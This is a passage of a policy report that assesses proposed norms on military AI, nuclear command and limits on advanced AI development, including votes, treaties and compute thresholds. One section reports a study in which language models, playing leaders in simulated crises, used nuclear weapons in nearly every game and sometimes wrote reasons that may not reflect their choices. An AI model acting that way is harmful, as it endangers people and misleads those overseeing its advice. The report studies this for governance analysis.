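Concordance could still restrain a government whose own public would accept a nuclear strike, if people in other countries would not. American officials have long expected allied publics to react worse than Americans would, and Schwartz (2024) quotes a government document with this prediction for Western Europe. But according to a summary on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, survey experiments in the United States and India found that support was no lower when an ally or partner used the weapon than when the respondents' own government did, in otherwise identical scenarios. Between 37 and 54 percent supported strikes by foreign countries. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear a wider nuclear war. The result also covers only the publics of countries friendly to the attacker, and people in neutral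 or hostile countries might have reacted very differently.

Critics have two main objections to this research. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that it relies on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. This is more realistic, but respondents then react to Trump as well as to the norm. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, argues that the theory behind the surveys reduces the explanations to norms and rational calculation, when each covers several mechanisms. For example, a respondent who refuses to use the bomb because it would set a precedent is making a rational calculation about the norm itself.

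Survey respondents also decide alone, in minutes, without advisers. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion in the Iran scenario, whereas in a real crisis foreign policy elites would probably speak out against a nuclear strike. One of the researchers warned against applying the findings directly to North Korea, which could retaliate.

Wargames provide better evidence about officials. In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly published a study of 26 political-military games that American officials and experts had played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Like survey respondents, they faced no real consequences, so the lack of consequences can't fully explain why so many respondents chose to use nuclear weapons. Wargame players have to defend their choices to colleagues,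 and many of the players in these games had spent their careers thinking about nuclear war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put AI models in a similar position. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

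By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

| Model (14 games each) | Reached nuclear use | Reached threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
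| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures somewhat overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Payne counts every option from a limited nuclear strike upward as use, but two of the higher options are only threats. Three times, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The game also included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, while Gemini chose its only all-out war.

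In their written reasoning, all three models treated the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold, but this seldom stopped them from crossing it. Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools. In one game Gemini wrote that crossing the threshold "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". GPT-5.2 expressed no horror at nuclear use either, but it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities. Payne concludes that the models were reluctant to cross a line, but that they drew it at total war rather than at the first use of a nuclear weapon.

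If so, a clear rule was not enough. The line was as clear to the models as the submarine rules were to the German naval staff in 1939. But the models' written reasons may not be their real ones, and the same is true of the reasons officials left in the archives. Payne found cases in which GPT-5.2 wrote that its position was deteriorating and then did little about it.

### How far the game pushed them

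The rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Several scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read about the nuclear taboo, but also that with the nation's survival at stake "all options must be considered". A model that follows instructions well might use nuclear weapons in such a game without being generally willing to use them.

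No human leaders played the same game, so Payne compares the results with history, in which no government has faced quite these incentives. Pauly's players are a closer comparison, but their games had different rules. Payne also cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Also in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts.

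Framing had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. But only the scenarios with deadlines threatened the country with destruction or the loss of something vital, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stakes.

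The differences between models matter more for Legro's argument than the overall rate. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed below nuclear use for all 40 turns. The norm and the briefing were the same, so the difference must have come from the models. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers, which may have taught it to avoid escalation. If so, training shaped the model roughly as the service's culture shaped the Royal Navy. This is a hypothesis, since Payne had no access to how OpenAI trained the model. With so few games, some of the differences may also be chance. The three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

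### Norms that depend on human reactions

Payne offers two explanations for the models' willingness to use nuclear weapons. One is that the taboo depends partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, and a model trained on text about them may not react as people do. The training data also include Cold War writings that treat small nuclear weapons as usable. The other is that the taboo looks stronger among humans than it ever was, because few crises have put it under enough pressure. The same doubt about durability applies to any rule that states have kept but have rarely been tempted to break.

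If the first explanation is right, durability and concordance may restrain an AI system less than they restrain people, because both work partly through habit, dread and concern for reputation. A model can describe all three accurately and still give them little weight. It has no career or country to lose, though its training or instructions may make it act as if it did.

Payne notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and human control over launch is also a proposed rule. But armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and an adviser can weaken a norm without having the authority to break it. A model that has to list every option will probably include some that a strong norm would have kept human staff from suggesting, and argue competently for each. The survey by Slovic and colleagues suggests this could matter, because some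 people who had rejected one nuclear strike accepted a smaller one when it was offered as an option.

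## Diplomatic records: proposed rules for military AI

Governments are discussing two rules that would reserve certain decisions to kill for humans, one on the use of nuclear weapons and the other on weapons that can choose their own targets. Neither rule is in a treaty, but diplomats have produced enough drafts, votes and declarations to judge both by Legro's criteria. Armies have also begun to use AI in war, and how they use it may matter more than the drafts.

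### What the nuclear powers have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France use similar words. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes their promise of "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Britain has separately promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times.

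According to GZERO Media (2024), 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that included this language. China would not accept it. On 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The statement by Biden and Xi covers less than the others because it applies only to the decision itself, not to the actions that inform it or carry it out. A government could let software watch for missiles, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response without breaking this promise, as long as a person gave the order. The longer wording also requires humans to be involved in the critical steps that lead up to the order.

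Negotiators usually expect precise wording to cost them signatures. Here the simpler and clearer wording gained the agreement of a major nuclear power that had refused the longer one, because it asked for less. It resembles the speed limit of 55 in the example from Abbott and colleagues, which is perfectly clear and doesn't slow down anyone who drives at 50. (The setting may also have mattered. Xi might have been willing to agree with an American president on something that China would not sign at a summit of American allies.)

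### Machines that warn and advise

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He did not have the authority to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but his report could have influenced that decision.

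In a made-up example, a warning system gives one false alarm a year. If officers have time and independent evidence, and recognize 99 percent of false alarms, they have about a 10 percent chance of passing on at least one as a real attack within ten years. If software tells hurried officers that the attack is confirmed, and they recognize only 80 percent of false alarms, the chance is 89 percent. Both arrangements comply with the US–China statement because a human still makes the decision.

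The longer American, British and French wording addresses this problem, but it doesn't define "involvement" or "critical". An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's assessment is involved in some sense. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says states have yet to settle questions such as how to define human control and what counts as oversight. It also warns that people under pressure may rely too heavily on an AI system's recommendations because the recommendations look more objective than human judgments.

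Machines can also help carry out an order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, once the leaders had switched the system on, it checked for nuclear explosions and for lost contact with the high command. If it found both, officers in a bunker could launch the missiles that would transmit the order to fire. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the officers and rejected it. It is hard to say whether Perimeter complies with the proposed rule. A human takes the last step, but the political leaders have only decided in advance, and in general terms, what should happen.

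A rule about nuclear command is also almost impossible for other states to check. They can count missiles from space, but no nuclear power would let them inspect the software that sorts its warning data. Reciprocity can do little to enforce a rule if nobody can see violations. Governments do have their own reasons to keep control, because they would seldom gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war without their approval. The exception is a government that fears it won't survive long enough to give the order. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that states unsure of their ability to retaliate would be the most tempted to automate.

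### The vote on nuclear command

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons.

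None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Britain and France opposed a demand for something they had already promised in similar words.

RSIS reports their reasons. The three Western powers objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan argued that the text left out some of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states run their systems.

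None of these reasons supports letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The dispute is over how far the rule extends, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that norms usually survive such disputes. But the benefits the Western powers had in mind are presumably in warning, planning and communications, where AI could mislead a human who still formally decides.

Mexico, which proposed the resolution, had softened the text to win support. In the machine-generated transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regrets that the text lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear states still did not support it. Switzerland voted in favor, but wanted more on what human control means for nuclear weapons and on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Mexico's changes did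 not win the support of any nuclear power, although they may have gained votes elsewhere.

The current US administration has been more hostile than its predecessor to international texts on military AI in general. The United States voted for a broad resolution in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's warning against a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". A government can object to global governance of AI in this way and still insist that only the president may order a nuclear strike. In December 2024, a month before the change of administration, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. An American officer is more likely to feel bound by that law than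 by a General Assembly resolution.

Diplomats made little progress in 2026. The five-yearly review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December, at a separate UN conference, 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. These countries have no nuclear weapons, so they could not break this norm themselves. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

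### Autonomous weapons and "meaningful human control"

A more basic problem with limiting autonomous weapons is that states disagree about what they are. The US Defense Department's directive on the subject defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, under which the weapon must operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. For some years, British doctrine applied the term "autonomous" only to machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent.

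These definitions give very different results for existing weapons. The table applies them to an Israeli munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, and a small drone that keeps following a target after its pilot has chosen it.

| Weapon | American definition | Chinese definition (2018) | Older British definition |
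|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that follows a chosen target | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

China defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that a government could support a total ban on them without giving up any weapon it has, or probably any it plans to build.

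Campaigners have tried to avoid the problem by defining what humans must do, rather than what machines must not do. Article 36, a British organization, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It caught on because almost everyone could accept it, but its supporters disagree about what it means. Some think a person should approve each attack. Others would let a commander set limits beforehand on where a weapon may search, for how long and for what kinds of target, as long as the commander understands how the weapon will behave within those limits.

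The United States has resisted the phrase and prefers its own directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests that somebody can intervene while the weapon is operating, but a commander could exercise judgment by deciding to release the weapon and then have no further contact with it. "Appropriate" also lets the required level fall as far as circumstances seem to justify. Neither phrase is precise in Franck's sense, since a government could defend almost any existing weapon under either.

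A compromise that has gained ground since about 2021 would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It recommends limits on targets, area and duration for the others. In Scharre and Lamberth's survey, complete bans did better than partial rules, so the proposed bans look more promising than the limits. But predictability is a matter of degree, and many armies would see little use in a battlefield weapon that must not target people.

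### Votes, declarations and summits

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 are almost the same, but the United States switched from voting in favour to voting against. It joined Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea, while China abstained. The resolutions also contain only modest requests. The 2025 text encouraged more discussion and called on the experts' group in Geneva to finish a set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". A vote in favour therefore shows support for talks, but gives little indication of which weapons a government would give up.

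The United States had earlier led its own effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023). Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though Russia and China had not. The declaration commits states to practices such as legal reviews, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it bans nothing. The first version, from February 2023, included human control of nuclear decisions, but the version that states endorsed that November omitted it.

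Support at the international summits on responsible military AI has fallen. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About the same number endorsed the document in Seoul, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defense minister said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, since they want responsible limits but fear falling behind adversaries that accept none.

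States have many forums for discussing military AI. In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting on military AI as a whole, three days of informal discussion in Geneva (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Vestner and Cleobury, in *AI in the Military Domain*, think it will be hard to build on the patchwork of existing initiatives because the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

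### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the 1980 rules on landmines and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for opening negotiations on an agreement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations at the November review conference.

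They failed, and early on 21 November the members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Thoni expects the work to separate weapons that international humanitarian law forbids from those that states could regulate.

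The decision leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Campaigners mostly blamed Russia for the years of obstruction before the conference, but blamed both countries for blocking stronger language during it. Most states came to the conference favoring a binding agreement, but under the consensus rule a single objection could stop one.

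Consensus in Geneva is weak evidence of concordance. All 128 members could agree on the word "elaborate" because it commits none of them to a result. States that want a stronger commitment could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a complete landmine ban did in the 1990s. They would probably get a clearer text, but the countries building the weapons would probably not sign it.

### Practice before diplomacy

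In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armed forces make norms by designing, testing and using weapons, usually without public debate, and that studying only the negotiations misses this. Each system that works acceptably changes how much human control officers and engineers regard as normal. Practice may already have lowered that amount by the time diplomats define an acceptable one.

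Air defense is their main example. Since the 1980s, navies have used guns that detect and shoot down missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Few people objected, since the targets were missiles and the guns protected crews. But the operators' role shrank to supervising a machine and stopping it if something went wrong, which is hard to do in a few seconds. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

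In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers have added software that lets a drone finish an attack after losing contact. The pilot still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. Once a drone can recognize and follow a tank, making it search for tanks takes much less additional work. ABC News reports activists' claims that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few places, but not widely.

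In Gaza, the dispute is about software that recommends targets. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools to help analysts. If the report is accurate, a human approved every target, so most definitions of an autonomous weapon would not cover the system.

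In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson argues that militaries have moved from experimenting with AI to using it in operations. The paper begins with the American and Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026. As with Lavender, outsiders have little way of knowing how much an AI system contributed to such an attack or how carefully anyone checked its output.

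Whether these practices are norms depends on the definition. If a norm is a shared sense of how one ought to behave, a navy that leaves its guns on automatic may only have a habit, because nobody would disapprove of a captain who switched to manual control in calm waters. Much of what Bode and Huelss describe could equally be what Legro calls organizational culture.

The prediction that established practice will prevail over rules matters more than its label, and the history of submarines supports it. Navies learned to sink merchant ships without warning in the First World War, and the rules that followed did not stop them from doing it again in the Second. But established practice does not always prevail. Armies also learned to use gas in the First World War, and the main European enemies did not return to it in the Second.

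### Why AI is hard to limit

Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI unrealistic because AI, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, is a general technology with uses throughout an armed force. They think states could still limit particular uses, such as AI in nuclear launch or in weapons that target people.

Even those limits do badly on most of the factors in the survey. A clear line is hard to draw because "AI" has no fixed meaning and a system's autonomy can increase gradually. Verification is even harder, because a drone that a pilot steers can look exactly like one that steers itself, and an army could turn the first into the second with a software update after an inspector had checked its code. Much of the technology is also commercial, so a limit might need the cooperation of many states. The military value of AI is uncertain, which could help if governments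 agree on limits before they discover how useful a weapon is, but could also make them reluctant to commit to any.

States could get around the verification problem by limiting something that observers can see. If they are worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software steers them. Schelling favored simple rules like this. But the ban would have been much easier to agree on before the war in Ukraine, where small armed drones became some of the most important weapons on both sides. States could also limit the computing hardware that advanced AI needs, which belongs with the wider proposals to restrict AI development.

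Neither norm is verifiable, but most governments would gain little military advantage from letting a machine start a nuclear war, whereas drones that can't be jammed are valuable and becoming more so. Judged by strategic advantage, the nuclear rule should last longer, even if diplomats never improve its wording.

### What armed services are likely to want

Organizational culture predicted the eight wartime choices Legro studied better than the strength of the norms did, so it makes sense to ask what today's military services favor. Nobody can answer this from a treaty, and the evidence below is much more limited than Legro's prewar files.

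Nuclear forces have spent decades building procedures to prevent unauthorized launches, including codes and the rule that no single person may act alone. The political scientist Peter Feaver described their task as making sure that the weapons always work when the leader orders it and never otherwise. A ban on machine decisions fits the "never" half of that task very well. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but that the United States must never let it make those decisions. Biden and Xi affirmed this narrow rule a few weeks later. It still lets the services use AI in warning and planning, where the "always" half of their task gives them good reasons to want speed.

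Perimeter suggests that a different culture could produce a different result. The Soviet system was tightly centralized and reluctant to trust officers to act on their own, so its planners had reason to consider leaving them out of decisions. Chinese military writers complain about their own commanders' inexperience and expect AI to transform warfare, which could make automated decisions attractive. But the ruling party insists on controlling the armed forces, and it may find machines that act without orders as unwelcome as officers who do.

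Military services within the same country are likely to differ over autonomous weapons. Navies and air defense units have relied on automatic fire for forty years and will probably defend it. Air forces led by pilots have tended to prefer drones that accompany a crewed aircraft. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. These branches may resemble the British air force of the 1930s, which owed its independence to the belief that bombers could win wars by themselves. An organization created to fight with unmanned machines has little reason to support limits on what they may do, and its officers will advise the government on whether to accept such limits.

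Commanders in any army also dislike weapons they can't predict, such as a drone that might attack its own side. This shared interest in reliability may restrain some of the most dangerous designs, but it protects civilians much less, because a reliable weapon can still be used against them.

### Scoring the two norms

The scores below are this report's own, based on Legro's questions and his scale from low to very high. Two of them are debatable. The nuclear norm's concordance would be low if judged only by the 2025 vote, since no nuclear power voted for it, but this report rates it medium to give some weight to the four that have affirmed human control in other texts. Counting the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons would give that norm medium concordance. This report rates it low because Legro rated the interwar limits on bombing low, even though the League of Nations had unanimously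 condemned the bombing of civilians.

If low counts as 1 and medium as 2, the nuclear norm scores 5 and the limits on autonomous weapons score 3. In 1939, the gas norm scored 7 and the bombing norm scored 3. The current scores suggest that governments will give up human control over targeting well before they give up the human decision to launch nuclear weapons. The index is a poor basis for a forecast, since it ranked the submarine rules first in 1939, but strategic advantage and military culture support the same conclusion.

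| Norm | Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Specificity | Medium | "No machine may decide to launch" is simple, but states disagree about warning, advice and oversight |
| | Durability | Low | Governments have stated the rule explicitly only since about 2022, and the one known temptation to break it came in the Soviet Union |
| | Concordance | Medium | The United States, Britain, France and China have affirmed versions of it, but none of the nine nuclear powers voted for the 2025 resolution |
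| Limits on autonomous weapons | Specificity | Low | States have no agreed definition of the weapon or of the human control they would require |
| | Durability | Low | No rule is in force, and practice in current wars is moving toward less human control |
| | Concordance | Low | Most states want a treaty, but the votes so far were for talks, and the United States and Russia resist binding limits |

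## Policy texts: proposed limits on developing advanced AI, and why they are vague

Other proposals would limit what anyone may build, whether or not an army ever uses it. The ban on German submarines after 1919 gives some reason to expect more from such limits than from promises about use. But AI systems are much harder for inspectors to count than submarines were.

### Three proposals

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers, but no government has. The organizers offer ten possible red lines, on subjects from nuclear launch to child safety, but say that the campaign does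 not focus on endorsing any of them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, and the institute's release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists Prince Harry among the signatories. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the statement. The institute's polling, cited by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found 64 percent agreement with the statement's position and 5 percent support for the status quo. The statement doesn't specify what percentage would count as buy-in.

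The most recent proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. At a committee hearing, Burnham described these principles as the start of a conversation (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

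The United States opposes international rules of this kind. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that American officials were pressing G20 members the same month not to create new bodies to govern AI. In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle" superintelligence (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)).

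China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control at the Shenzhen talks, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US and Chinese governments may be closer than their speeches suggest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September.

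On Legro's criteria, all three proposals are weak:

| Proposal | Specificity | Durability | Concordance among governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Low: no lines chosen yet | Low: made in 2025 | Low: no government has signed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Medium: a complete ban, but on something without an agreed definition | Low: made in 2025 | Low: neither leading AI power supports it |
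| Human control of all AI | Low: no agreed test of control | Low: made in November 2026 | Low: China uses similar words, but the United States opposes international rules |

Under the scoring used for the military norms, the ban on superintelligence gets 4 and the other two proposals get 3, the same score as the limits on autonomous weapons. New proposals always score low on durability, so drafters can do the most to improve specificity.

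### Where the vagueness comes from

Some of the vagueness comes from the technology, because AI becomes more capable by degrees, whereas a shell either contains gas or doesn't. The superintelligence statement concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If successive models beat the best humans at 80, 88, 93 and 96 out of 100 such tasks, one government might think that the third model had crossed the line, while another thought that none had. The proposed ban also applies to development rather than use, so somebody would have to judge a model before it was trained, when even its developer doesn't know exactly what it will be able to do.

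Limits are also hard to define because the same system has many uses. One suggested red line would ban deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". A model that can help a company produce a vaccine contains much of the information a person would need to grow a dangerous virus. On a strict reading, "facilitate" covers every capable chatbot, while on a loose reading it covers none, because each developer can point to its filters.

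*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A common objection to the comparison, according to the review, is that AI has many uses. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts for similar reasons that states can ban AI techniques. Maas thinks red lines have worked better in the past, but they require somebody to specify the harm.

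Developing AI often involves no visible act of "use". The survivors of the *Athenia* could say when and where the torpedo hit, whereas a developer may cross a line inside its own data center, over several months, with no outside witnesses. Another suggested red line would forbid AI systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". AI already does part of the research that improves AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, not counting equity. If people do a little less of the research each month and a manager approves every budget, there may be no day on which the company clearly breaks the rule.

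Governments also have no agreed test for "control". Controlling an AI system could mean being able to switch it off, getting it to do what people intend, or noticing in time when it goes wrong. An engineer who can switch a system off but takes a month to notice a problem has control in the first sense but not the last. The first British guardrail seems to require all three, since its conditions are that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

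Britain's AI Security Institute doubts that anyone can currently guarantee this. In a letter to Burnham quoted by Faisal, the institute warns that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. If the institute is right, no developer can show that it meets the guardrail, and on a strict reading the models now in use already violate it. Burnham has not asked companies to withdraw them, so "control" presumably means something weaker. The institute plans to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and these may supply a test.

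The last source of vagueness is political, because broad wording attracts more signatories. One of the suggested red lines would ban AI systems that nobody can immediately shut down once "meaningful human control" is lost, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it already divides states. Taken literally, this ban would stop companies from publishing powerful models for download, because a developer can't switch off other people's copies. Yet Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models this way, signed the call. It could do so because the call doesn't commit it to any particular red line.

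The campaign also lists US Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Stan recalls that Vance warned the Paris AI summit against paralyzing the technology with regulation, and that the United States declined to sign the summit's statement. Vance may have changed his mind since, but people with very different policies can also use the word "guardrails", which Burnham credited to Trump.

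The petitions can be vague and still serve their purpose. The superintelligence statement was written to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligent systems, and a short, broad text does that well. Problems arise when governments treat such a text as a rule.

### Counting computation

Lawmakers have one exact measure to use in regulating AI, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26. Both laws impose duties on the developers of these models, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but neither forbids building them.

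These thresholds avoid several of the problems above. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and it doesn't depend on what the model is for. Large data centers are also easier to find than software. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips much as the nuclear powers control the materials for a bomb. Both thresholds are powers of ten, the sort of conspicuous number that Schelling would have expected people to settle on, but the two legislatures chose different powers.

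The main weakness of a computation threshold is that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving it about every eight months for language models. If this trend continues, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today, three times the Californian threshold, could be matched in about 13 months by one trained with computation below the threshold.

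| Months from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | 7.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 40 | 9.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The same capability falls below California's threshold after about 13 months and below the European one after a little more than three years. If it was dangerous enough to regulate at first, it is just as dangerous below the thresholds, and more developers can then afford it.

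A threshold on training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. A model often gives better answers if it works on a problem for longer, or tries many solutions and keeps the best one. A developer could therefore train a smaller model, stay under the threshold, and make up some of the difference in performance by running it longer.

Thresholds also become too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will use more than 10^26 operations to train models that are unremarkable by the standards of the day. Lawmakers can adjust the number, and the European Commission has the power to do so, but this would be harder in a treaty between rival states.

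### Tested capabilities and specific acts

A rule can instead depend on how a model performs in tests. It might forbid releasing a model if people without training in biology complete a hazardous laboratory task twice as often with its help as without it. Such a rule is tied much more closely to the danger, and it would apply however little the model cost to train.

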